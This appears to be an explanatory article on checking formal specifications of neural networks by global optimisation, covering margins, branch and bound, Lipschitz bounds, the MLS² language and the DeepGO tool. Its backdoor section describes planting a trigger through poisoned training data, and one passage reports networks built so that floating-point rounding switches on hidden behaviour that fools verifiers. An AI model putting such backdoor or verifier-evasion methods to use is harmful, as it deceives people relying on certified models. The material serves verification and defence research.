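# Checking formal specifications of machine-learning models by global optimisation

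## Turning a requirement into a search for the worst case

A formal specification of a machine-learning model is a precise statement of what the model must do, usually on every input in some stated set. Global optimisation means finding the smallest or largest value a function takes over a whole set, rather than only within a small region of it. One can use it to check a specification by searching for the input on which the model comes closest to breaking it. If the model meets the specification on that input, it meets it on all the others.

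Formal methods use logic and mathematics to prove that a program is correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces them to the work of Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur in the late 1960s. Parts of the aircraft industry now use them routinely. Engineers there run an analyser called Astrée on programs of a few million lines to prove that certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array, cannot occur.

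In ordinary software, a programmer writes down the intended behaviour. If an aircraft must raise an alarm whenever another comes within a certain distance, some line of the program compares the distance with a number, and a reader can check that line against the requirement. A trained model contains no such line, because its behaviour comes from all of its internal numbers, called weights, at once. Its developers collect examples, choose a general form for the model, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples.

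The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks taking up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An engineer can look up an entry in the table, but nobody can find in the networks' weights the rule that a distant, slow intruder calls for no turn.

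So the specification has to come from outside the model. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write down several requirements directly. This is harder for images. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense, since the standard it should meet is human perception. They use a local requirement instead. The user defines a region around one image within which every picture should look the same to a person, and the classifier must give the same label throughout. This property, robustness, is much weaker than correctness, because a classifier that consistently labels a lorry as a bird across the whole region still satisfies it.

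### From "every input" to one number

Write X for the set of allowed inputs and m(x) for the margin at input x: a number, computed from the model's output, that is positive where the specification holds and negative where the model breaks it. For a classifier the margin is the right label's score minus the highest other score. The specification then reads

for every x in X, m(x) > 0

and this is true exactly when

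the minimum of m(x) over X is greater than 0.

If the minimum is positive, every margin is positive, because no margin lies below the minimum. Conversely, if every margin is positive, so is the minimum, because it is the margin at some input. The converse requires a minimum to exist, which it does when m is continuous and X is bounded and includes its own edges. For example, m(x) = x is positive everywhere on the interval 0 < x ≤ 1 but has no minimum there, because the interval excludes its left end. When the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, and the specification needs a rule for how to count it.

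In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) use this reduction as a standard form for a wide class of requirements. The combined margin of two requirements is the smaller of their margins if both must hold, and the larger if either is enough. Any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs can therefore be checked from the sign of a single number, the minimum of the combined margin. If that minimum is positive, its size measures by how much the model satisfies the specification.

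The problem is still hard. Most networks in this literature use ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two modes, so a naive search through n of them has 2ⁿ cases to check, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case.

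### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by eye helps to keep the terms apart. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

w(x) = ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(0.6 − x) + 0.1

The requirement is that w stay positive, so the margin is w itself. At any input at most one of the ReLUs is above zero, and together they give the distance from x to 0.6. The graph is a V that falls from 0.7 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.6 and rises to 0.5 at x = 1. Its steepest slope in either direction is 1. Its minimum is 0.1, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1.

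Two bounds together show that the minimum of w is 0.1. Evaluating w at 0.6 gives 0.1, so the minimum is at most 0.1. Evaluating w at any input gives an upper bound in this way. The lower bound took an argument about all inputs. A ReLU is never negative, so w is at least 0.1 everywhere.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The usual way to hunt for a bad input is gradient descent: start somewhere in X, work out in which direction the margin falls fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat. On w this finds the minimum from any starting point. Turning the two neurons upside down changes that:

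v(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.6) − ReLU(0.6 − x)

The graph now peaks at x = 0.6 and falls on both sides. A search that starts at 0.8 moves right and stops at x = 1, a local minimum, because no small step inside the interval lowers v any further. The value there is 0.1, which is positive, but v(0) is −0.1, and every input below 0.1 breaks the requirement.

A few restarts would expose the problem if the model had one input, but with thousands of pixels, no number of failed restarts shows that no counterexample exists. Bunel and colleagues reject gradient descent as a verifier because it cannot establish whether the point where it stops is a global minimum. Searching for counterexamples without being able to rule them out is called falsification, and it is useful when it finds one.

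The field's annual competition now includes tasks that a tool will get wrong if it treats a failed attack as a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these tasks, called SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples where standard gradient attacks tend to miss them. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, optimises from the most promising ones, and can answer that a specification holds when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

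### Lower bounds and what they settle

One source of lower bounds is a limit on how fast the margin can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs x and y,

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|

For w, K is 1. Since w(0.3) = 0.4, w stays above zero for every input less than 0.4 away from 0.3, and the DeepGO algorithm combines steps like this one to prove the whole requirement. K has to be a true limit, because an estimate from a sample of slopes may be too small, which could make the resulting bound false. A larger K than necessary is safe, but each evaluation then covers fewer inputs. With K = 10, the same evaluation would cover only the inputs within 0.04 of 0.3. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already noted in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a small limit guarantees that small changes to an input have little effect, but a large limit doesn't show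 whether they do.

Another way to get a lower bound is to push ranges of values through the network. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The requirement is that y stays above −5. Taken separately, each ReLU lies between 0 and 4, so y is at least −8 and the margin, y + 5, is at least −3. At the corner (2, 2), y = −4 and the margin is 1. The minimum margin therefore lies between −3 and 1, so these bounds don't show whether the requirement holds.

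The lower bound is loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although one is always zero. Splitting the inputs into those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 tightens the bound. In each half, one ReLU is zero, so y is at least −4, the margin is at least 1, and the requirement holds. This is a small example of branch and bound, which splits a problem, bounds each part, and discards the parts that cannot change the answer.

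The difference between the upper and the lower bound is the gap. In the toy example it was 4 before the split and 0 after it. Someone who wants the minimum itself runs the search until the gap falls to a chosen tolerance, ε. Someone who only wants a verdict can often stop earlier:

- If the lower bound is positive, the specification holds on all of X, and the bound is a proof.
- If the upper bound is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample.
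- If zero lies between the bounds, the question is undecided.

A small gap does not always help. Bounds of −0.002 and 0.003 meet a tolerance of 0.01 and settle nothing.

Katz and colleagues got all three outcomes when they ran their verifier on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved one property, about distant and slower intruders, for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. A related property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which they reported a result. Those counterexamples were real, but the behaviour was later found to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the specification had not allowed for this. When a counterexample shows that a model does not meet its specification, the specification may be what needs changing.

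Undecided cases remain common on harder networks. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It left 2,994 questions undecided, about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. On one of the six networks, it left 14% undecided.

### Sound, complete, and on which machine

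A verifier is sound if it never reports that a specification holds when it does not. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Neither property is much use alone. A tool that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the opposite example of a plain search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search never misses a true property, so it counts as complete, but its "true" is unreliable. The competition's scoring penalises wrong verdicts but not undecided ones. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an undecided case earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

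*Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper on branch and bound, corrects an assumption in earlier work about completeness. It shows that a search can go through every possible split, with sound bounds throughout, and still end without an answer.

Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network. Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so the order and precision of the operations affect the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks in which such differences switch on hidden behaviour, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to the attack. Those networks were designed to deceive; ordinary rounding is a milder problem, and a comfortable margin gives some protection against it.

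In a statistical test, the tester instead draws inputs at random from a stated distribution and infers, with stated confidence, how often the specification fails under that distribution. Even when the failure rate is very close to zero, there may be a counterexample that the draws never reached, whereas a positive minimum rules out counterexamples.

### How the field began

Accounts differ on who verified a neural network first. Bunel and colleagues credit a 2001 method by Zakrzewski for networks with one hidden layer. Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella, whose case study used a network with three hidden neurons. Making their encoding ten times more precise made it a hundred times larger, which suggested that the method would scale poorly to bigger networks.

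Interest grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers change their output when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. They used optimisation to find these altered images, which they called adversarial examples. Random noise rarely had the same effect, and tests on ordinary images had revealed little of the problem.

Two verifiers for larger networks followed. Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, reduced the region around an image to a finite set of points and searched it layer by layer. It sometimes found adversarial examples in seconds, though Urban and Miné judge that full verification takes too much computation to be practical for large images. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLUs. It could verify networks with 300 hidden nodes, while earlier dedicated tools had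 managed 10 to 20. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between those tried. Bunel and colleagues then showed that Reluplex and several of its contemporaries were all forms of branch and bound, so verification could be treated as global optimisation.

The competition has run every year since 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, on networks of up to 138 million parameters, and the runner-up, vibecheck, was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The tools read specifications in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Its first version could not express requirements that involve running the same network more than once, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". A second version, released in 2026, removes that restriction.

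## MLS²: a specification language to be checked by global optimisation

A VNN-LIB file is used to check whether any allowed input to a trained network can produce an output that breaks a given rule. Some requirements do not fit that form. A hospital may want to know whether an outsider could tell from a model's answers that a certain patient was in the training data. A buyer may worry that somebody tampered with the data before training began. In 2022 Xiaowei Huang, one of the developers of the verifier DLV, proposed MLS², a language for such requirements, with Wenjie Ruan, Qiyi Tang and Xingyu Zhao. They recommended checking the requirements by global optimisation. Saddek Bensalem and Changshun Wu joined them for the journal version, Bensalem, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*. Its abstract presents a language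 and argues for a class of methods, but mentions no new tool or measurements.

The language can express ten known safety and security properties. The table phrases each as a question and lists the information a checker would need besides the trained model.

| Property | Question | Needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | How often is the model wrong on the inputs it meets in use? | How likely each input is, and the right answers |
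| Uncertainty | Does the model's doubt about an answer match its chance of being wrong? | How likely each input is, and the right answers |
| Robustness | Can a small change to an input change the output? | Nothing |
| Data poisoning | Can tampered training data change the model's answers? | What training produces from other data |
| Backdoor | Can tampered training data plant a trigger that forces a chosen answer? | What training produces from other data |
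| Model stealing | Can an outsider build a copy by querying the model? | What the outsider can do |
| Membership inference | Can an outsider tell whether a record was in the training data? | What training produces without that record |
| Model inversion | Can an outsider reconstruct training data from the model? | What the outsider can do |
| Interpretability | Does an explanation of an answer match what the model does? | The method that produces the explanations |
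| Fairness | Does the model treat people alike where it should? | Depends on the definition |

The information needed to check fairness depends on how fairness is defined. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), which uses an existing logic called StatEL to describe properties of learned models, cites a survey that sorts fairness notions into independence, separation and sufficiency. All three concern frequencies in a population, so checking them requires data about that population. Another notion is that changing only a person's sex must not change the decision, and checking this requires only two runs of the same network.

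### Stages and distributions

MLS² formulas combine ordinary logic with two further ingredients. One is time. The symbol □ means "always" and ♢ means "at some time in the future", and the words "training" and "inference" are true while the system is in that stage of its life, inference being the stage in which people use the model. The other ingredient is probability. In his lecture slides, Huang, in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, lists the statistical building blocks (atoms) from which the formulas start:

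- P(W | d), the posterior distribution over weights given a dataset d. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so one dataset can lead to many different networks. This distribution describes how likely each of them is.
- D, the distribution from which the data come.
- P(Ŷ | d, w), the distribution of the labels that a model with weights w predicts on d.
- A distance between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

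For two distributions p and q over labels, the KL divergence is the sum over all labels y of p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when p and q are the same. If p gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from p to q is about 0.23, but from q to p it is about 0.31. A specification with a threshold of 0.25 would therefore pass or fail depending on the order in which its writer put p and q.

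### Robustness

Huang writes the robustness property as follows, here with the quantifier in words:

φ_rob(w, x) = □(inference ⇒ φ¹_rob(w, x))

φ¹_rob(w, x) = for every r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ c, |P(ŷ | x + r, w) − P(ŷ | x, w)| ≤ ε_rob

Here w stands for the model's weights and x for one input. The perturbation r is a list of changes to x, one per pixel if x is an image. Its length ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and c limits that length. P(ŷ | x, w) is the probability the model gives to the label ŷ, which is normally its answer on x. ε_rob is the largest change in that probability the user will accept. It is part of the specification and is separate from ε, the tolerance at which an optimiser may stop.

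An optimiser has to maximise the change in probability over all perturbations r of length at most c. The weights and the input stay fixed, and every number comes from the network, so nothing has to be estimated from data. Subtracting the change from ε_rob gives a margin, and here a margin of zero counts as a pass.

Suppose a model with a single input x and two labels gives the label A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). At x = 0.5 that is 0.88. With c = 0.2, the perturbation r = 0.2 raises the probability to 0.94 and r = −0.2 lowers it to 0.77. The largest change is 0.11, so the property fails for ε_rob = 0.1, although A remains the model's answer. Conversely, a drop from 0.51 to 0.47 changes the answer but satisfies the formula. So φ_rob differs slightly from the label-preserving robustness that most verifiers check. It guarantees an unchanged label only if the original probability exceeds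 one half by more than ε_rob.

The □ has little effect in this formula because w and x are fixed, so φ¹_rob is true either at all times or at none. Time would matter if the developers kept retraining the model, because each new set of weights would need its own check.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden reaction to a trigger. An attacker might add pictures with a small yellow square to the training data, all labelled "speed limit", so that the trained model gives this answer whenever it sees the square. For a model with known weights, Huang's formula for having no backdoor is:

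φ¹_bac(w) = there is no r such that, for every x and every label y, P(y_adv | x + r, w) ≥ P(y | x + r, w)

Now r is the trigger and y_adv the answer the attacker wants. Call the probability of y_adv minus the highest probability of any other label the attacker's lead. A trigger works if the lead is at least zero on every input, which means that its minimum over x is at least zero. The optimiser must then find the trigger for which that minimum is largest:

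maximise over r the minimum over x of the lead

If the result is negative, the model has no backdoor of this kind. The search over inputs is nested inside the search over triggers. One input on which a trigger fails is enough to reject that trigger. Proving that a trigger works requires a lower bound over all inputs from the inner search, and proving that no trigger works requires an upper bound over all triggers from the outer search.

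The full property concerns the training process:

φ_bac(w, d_train, d_adv) = ¬♢(training ∧ φ²_bac(d_train) ∧ ¬φ²_bac(d_train ∪ d_adv))

The formula φ²_bac(d) is φ¹_bac with each probability replaced by its average over P(W | d), the distribution of weights that training on d may produce. φ_bac rules out the case where training on the clean data d_train gives no backdoor but training on d_train plus the attacker's additions d_adv gives one.

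Nobody can calculate P(W | d) exactly for a network of useful size, so a checker would have to estimate the averages, for instance by training many networks on each dataset. With 100 networks, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts an estimated probability within about 0.14 of the true one with 95% confidence, but only for one trigger and one input chosen in advance. An optimiser searches for the most extreme value of the estimated objective, which is where the estimate is most likely to be off. Even a perfect optimiser would prove something only about the 100 networks. Extending the result to the training process would need a statistical argument that covers all triggers and inputs at once.

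The formula also has problems that better estimates would not solve:

- It puts no limit on r. Take a model that answers A whenever its single input exceeds 0.5, on inputs between 0 and 1. Adding r = 1 to any of them gives A, so even the cleanly trained model has a "trigger". Then φ²_bac(d_train) is false and φ_bac is true whatever the attacker did. A usable version needs a limit like the c in the robustness formula.
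- It requires the trigger to work on every input. A trigger that works on 99% of them is a serious attack, yet the formula does not count it as a backdoor.
- It compares averages. Suppose one training run in five produces a network that always obeys the trigger, while the other four produce networks that are certain of the right label. The attacker's label then averages 0.2 and the right label 0.8, so φ²_bac holds although a fifth of the networks have the backdoor.

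The attacker's data, d_adv, are also given in advance. To show that no tampering could succeed, one would have to maximise over d_adv as well, and train again for each candidate dataset.

### Generalisation

Robustness and backdoors both lead to a worst case. Generalisation does not. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, a group that includes four authors of the journal version, define the generalisation error of a network N as

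G(N) = the sum over all inputs x of 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · Op(x)

The function f gives the right answer for each input. The bracket is 1 if the network's answer differs from f(x) and 0 otherwise. Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x is the next input the system receives. G(N) is thus the probability that the network fails on the next input, which is the quantity that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses for reliability.

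A specification would set a limit on G(N), say one failure in 10,000. Checking a given network against that limit means summing over all inputs rather than searching for one, because a single counterexample adds only its own probability to G(N). Both f and Op are unknown outside the collected data, so G(N) can only be estimated.

Optimisation is needed to find where the error originates. The 2023 paper splits the error into three parts. Suppose a network fails on 5% of inputs, the best network with the same architecture would fail on 3%, and the best possible classifier of any kind would fail on 1%. The estimation error is then 2 percentage points, the approximation error is another 2, and the Bayes error is the remaining 1, which no training can remove, for example because people disagree about the right label. Finding the 3% would require minimising G globally over all possible weights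 of the architecture. There may be millions of these weights, and G is known only through a sample.

The authors conclude that certainty is out of reach for systems in an open environment. For ordinary software, engineers can at least argue that a program may be free of faults, whereas in machine-learning models failures are too easy to find. The paper therefore aims for statements of the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

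in which ε and δ are small numbers (this ε is again a different one, a limit on the error rate). To get there, the authors pair the network with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input as it arrives. The monitor groups past inputs into boxes according to their similarity, marks each box as good or bad, and accepts a decision if the new input falls into a good one. A monitor that rejects everything would make the system perfectly safe and useless. The authors can bound the error within a box, and also how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs to one of the boxes. They leave the combination of the two bounds to future work.

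Such statements could then form parts of a formula about a whole vehicle. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) had already described a temporal logic for this, with predicates such as "x is a pedestrian". That predicate refers to what x actually is, and the logic allows for failures of the perception network, but it does not cover weaknesses such as poor robustness or a backdoor. In the 2023 scheme, the predicate carries its own ε and δ and can concern either the current input alone or all possible next inputs. The 2023 paper recommends the per-input version where a perception failure may coincide with failures elsewhere in the vehicle. MLS² is used within the all-inputs version to specify the network's properties.

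### What existing tools can read

The languages that verifiers now accept are narrower than MLS² and much more exact. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the second version of the competition's format a grammar, a type system and a mathematical meaning, all formalised in the proof assistant Agda. A query declares one or more networks and lists conditions on their inputs, outputs and, if needed, hidden layers. The verifier then checks whether any inputs meet all the conditions. Users therefore write down the violation, and the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the specification holds. They must also declare the number type, such as 32-bit floating point. Version 1.0 left this open, and it matters for the rounding attacks of Szász and colleagues.

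The inner part of the robustness formula fits this format. The original probability P(ŷ | x, w) is a constant, the limit on r is a condition on the sum of squared changes, and the violation is a new probability more than ε_rob above or below the constant.

The backdoor formula φ¹_bac cannot be expressed directly. The conditions contain no quantifiers, and the query as a whole is a single "there exist inputs", while a backdoor requires "there exists a trigger such that for every input". But a finite query can still prove the absence of a backdoor. For example, a query can declare 20 copies of the network, one for each of 20 images, and check whether a single trigger within the agreed limit changes all 20 answers to y_adv. If no such trigger exists, then none works on all images either, and φ¹_bac holds. If the solver finds one, it is only a candidate, because it may fail on another image.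 The second version of the language has a keyword that marks the copies as the same network, so that a solver can reuse results from one copy for the others.

CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List, lets users write specifications at a higher level. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a language with "for all" and "exists", vector operations, and formulas that can include several models. One example requires that the first outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125 when their five inputs are between 0 and 1. CAISAR translates such specifications for nine existing verifiers. When a verifier cannot accept a formula as written, CAISAR builds part of the formula into a new network graph and passes that graph to the verifier.

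CAISAR also addresses what its developers call the embedding gap. Many systems rescale their inputs before the network receives them, so a specification written in metres may be checked against a network that takes numbers between −1 and 1. CAISAR lets the user include the rescaling in the specification. Alberti and colleagues also call the language of another tool, Vehicle, promising, and add that such languages have to be expressive and still translate to many verifiers.

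VNN-LIB and CAISAR treat a model as a fixed function from inputs to outputs. Neither has a symbol for the training stage or for a distribution over weights, so neither can express φ_bac or the generalisation error, except through approximations that a user builds by hand from a finite number of networks or data points.

### Why global optimisation, and for which properties

In the journal version, Bensalem and colleagues prefer global optimisation because its methods provably converge to the optimal solution and many of them bound how far the current solution is from it. A user who runs out of time still has the current solution and that bound, whereas a solver that only answers yes or no gives no result if it stops early.

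The form of the formulas also suits some global optimisers, which need only to evaluate the objective and know a limit on how fast it changes, whereas methods that translate a network into constraints need a description of every neuron. Averages over sampled networks work well with these optimisers because if the outputs of 100 networks all have Lipschitz constant K, so does their average. The search can then treat the average as a single function, though each evaluation requires running all 100 networks.

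The journal version also adds model checking to the title. A model checker explores all the states that a description of a system can reach and decides whether a temporal formula holds in it. Huang (2022) concluded in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, his keynote at the 2022 conference, that an expressive formal language would probably help with handling several properties at once. In the later lecture he changed this to a formal language "with a model checking algorithm". The natural division is for the model checker to handle □ and ♢ and for the optimiser to decide the statements inside them, which contain nearly all the difficulty in the robustness and backdoor formulas.

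Robustness is the only one of the ten properties for which worst-case bounds are routine. In the keynote, Huang named three obstacles to verification: it scales poorly, it works mostly for robustness, and it handles only deterministic quantities, although most problems in machine learning are statistical. The later lecture, which cites work from 2024, repeats all three. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues similarly found that the field still centres on robustness, though they cite formal specifications for fairness and for explanations.

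For some of the other properties, optimisers are used for falsification: they search for violations but cannot rule them out. Huang describes a genetic algorithm, SAFARI, which searches for small changes to an input that most distort the explanation of the model's answer, and a gradient method that picks which training labels to corrupt in a graph neural network. He lists model stealing, membership inference and model inversion as known threats, but his overview of verification contains no method for them. He also doubts that human experts can always write a complete specification, given how much the environment and the model change.

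Even for robustness, the choice of optimiser determines which problems are feasible. According to the 2023 paper by Bensalem and colleagues, some verifiers are limited by the number of neurons in the network and others by the number of input dimensions that may vary. Lipschitz-based global optimisation is limited by input dimensions, so it can handle a large network if only a few of its inputs vary.

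## DeepGO: bounding a network's output from its Lipschitz constant

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool designed as an alternative to verifiers such as Reluplex, which translate every neuron into constraints. DeepGO needs only a Lipschitz constant K for the objective and the network's outputs on inputs it selects.

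### Why common layers are Lipschitz

A network is a chain of layers, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If one layer stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. It is therefore enough to find a Lipschitz constant for each kind of layer.

A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and adds fixed numbers, which cancel when one output is subtracted from another. W can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most its operator norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. An activation function then acts on each number separately. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so it never widens a difference, and neither does tanh, an S-shaped curve whose slope peaks at 1. The sigmoid, also S-shaped,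 has a slope of at most 1/4, though Ruan and colleagues use the looser but valid bound of 1/2. They also cover softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Szegedy and colleagues had already dealt with ReLU and max-pooling layers.

The two-neuron network w from the first section shows how loose the product can be. Its first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1, and its second layer adds the two results. Each layer has an operator norm of √2, so the product gives K = 2. This is a valid bound, but the steepest slope of w is only 1 because the two ReLUs are never active together.

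*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a classifier's label cannot be Lipschitz, since it jumps from one value to another, so the objective has to use the scores that determine the label. It also distinguishes attention layers, the central component of language models, from the standard layers for which the argument holds.

### Reachability

DeepGO takes a box of inputs, in which each input varies within its own interval, and a Lipschitz function o of the network's outputs. It computes approximations l and u to the smallest and largest values of o over the box, each within a tolerance ε:

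minimum − ε ≤ l ≤ minimum + ε

maximum − ε ≤ u ≤ maximum + ε

The network is continuous and the box is connected, so the output takes every value between its true minimum and maximum. The 2018 definition included only the left half of the first line and the right half of the second, so any interval inside the true range satisfied it. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) added the other halves.

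The choice of o determines what DeepGO computes. If o is the probability of one label, the result is that label's output range. If o is the margin, its minimum shows whether the label can change. Ruan and colleagues use the largest lead of any other label, which is the margin with its sign reversed (and zero where the margin is positive), and warn that the approximation can introduce an error of up to 2ε into the verdict. A user can avoid this error by accepting only a proven lower bound on the margin as evidence of safety.

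They also use the width of the range, u − l, to compare the robustness of networks, but this can mislead. If a label's probability varies between 75% and 100%, no other label can become the most probable. If it varies between 49% and 51%, another label may, even though the range is much narrower.

### The saw-tooth search

Suppose only one input varies. Once the search has evaluated w at a point y, the Lipschitz condition gives a lower bound everywhere else:

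w(x) ≥ w(y) − K · |x − y|

The right-hand side is a tent with its peak at y. Each evaluation gives a tent, and taking the highest tent at each x gives a saw-tooth line that never rises above w. The lowest point of this line is a lower bound on the minimum of w, and the lowest value evaluated so far is an upper bound. Piyavskii and Shubert each published this method in 1972.

Between two neighbouring evaluated points a < b, the tip lies at

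x* = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K)

and its height is

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

The search picks the lowest tip, evaluates w at its x*, and replaces it with two new tips, one on each side. Both have height (z + w(x*))/2, halfway between the old tip and the new value. The search repeats this until the gap is at most ε, or stops earlier if only the sign of the minimum matters.

For w on the inputs from 0 to 1, with K = 2, the search runs as follows.

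| Input evaluated | w there | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.125 |
| 0.4125 | 0.2875 | 0.15 | −0.125 |
| 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.15 | 0.03125 |

After the first two evaluations, the only tip is at 0.55, with a height of −0.4. Evaluating w there gives 0.15 and leaves two tips at −0.125, one on each side. The fourth evaluation raises only the left tip, so the lower bound does not change. (Ruan and colleagues overlook such ties in their convergence proof, where they state that the bound rises at every step.) The fifth raises the right tip, and the lower bound becomes 0.03125. Since this is positive, w is positive on the whole interval. Five runs of the network have therefore proved the requirement, although the gap between the bounds is still about 0.12.

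With K = 1, the first two evaluations would have been enough, because they give a lower bound of 0.1, which is the exact minimum. With K = 10, the search would need about 18 evaluations even if every point were perfectly placed.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "anytime approximate guarantee" for bounds like these, which keep improving until they meet.

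### Many inputs

For two inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

minimum of w over x₁ and x₂ = minimum over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = minimum over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂)

If w changes no faster than K, neither does φ, so the saw-tooth search also works on φ. But each evaluation of φ requires a complete search over x₂. If every one-dimensional search takes 10 evaluations, two inputs require 100 runs of the network and eight inputs require 100 million. An adaptive version keeps all the unfinished searches open and gives the next evaluation to the most promising one. This often saves work, but in the worst case the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

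Each inner search stops within a set tolerance, so the outer search works with slightly wrong values. Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the tolerances. With eight levels and a tolerance of 0.01 at each, the total error is at most 0.08. The user has to subtract this amount from the lower bound before treating the bound as proven.

They also prove that the reachability problem is NP-complete. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The proof constructs a network with one input per variable, positive for true and negative for false, and one output per clause, negative if the clause holds and zero if it does not. The largest output is therefore negative exactly when every clause holds, so a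 method that could always find the minimum of that largest output quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

According to Ruan and colleagues, the difficulty here grows with the number of inputs that have to change, whereas in Katz and colleagues' similar result for Reluplex it grows with the number of neurons. Network size still has some effect, because a larger network takes longer to run and the product of layer norms, and therefore K, tends to grow with depth.

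### Experiments with two inputs and with eight pixels

The first comparison tested DeepGO against Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool that combines local search with mixed-integer programming. It used six networks, each with one output and two inputs between 0 and 10. The tolerance was 0.01.

| Layers | Neurons | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 115 s |
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 838 s |
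| 1 | 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | timeout |
| 1 | 500 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | timeout |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 478 s | timeout |
| 6 | 250 | 15.1 s | 588 s | timeout |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, and SHERLOCK took 36 times as long. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the last two networks. On the other four, DeepGO was about twice as fast in total. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a laptop and copied the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper, which used a 23-core workstation. They also trained their own networks on that paper's data, so the networks may have differed too. Although the hardware favoured the other tools, the test problem suited DeepGO because it has only two inputs, which is close to DeepGO's best case.

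In the second set of experiments, Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks, with 5 to 19 layers, to recognise handwritten digits in images of 14 × 14 pixels. They chose four patches of eight pixels and let each pixel in a patch take any value. Testing every network on every patch in 20 images required 560 analyses. No network was safe on every patch and image, and two of the patches were clearly more fragile than the others across all seven networks.

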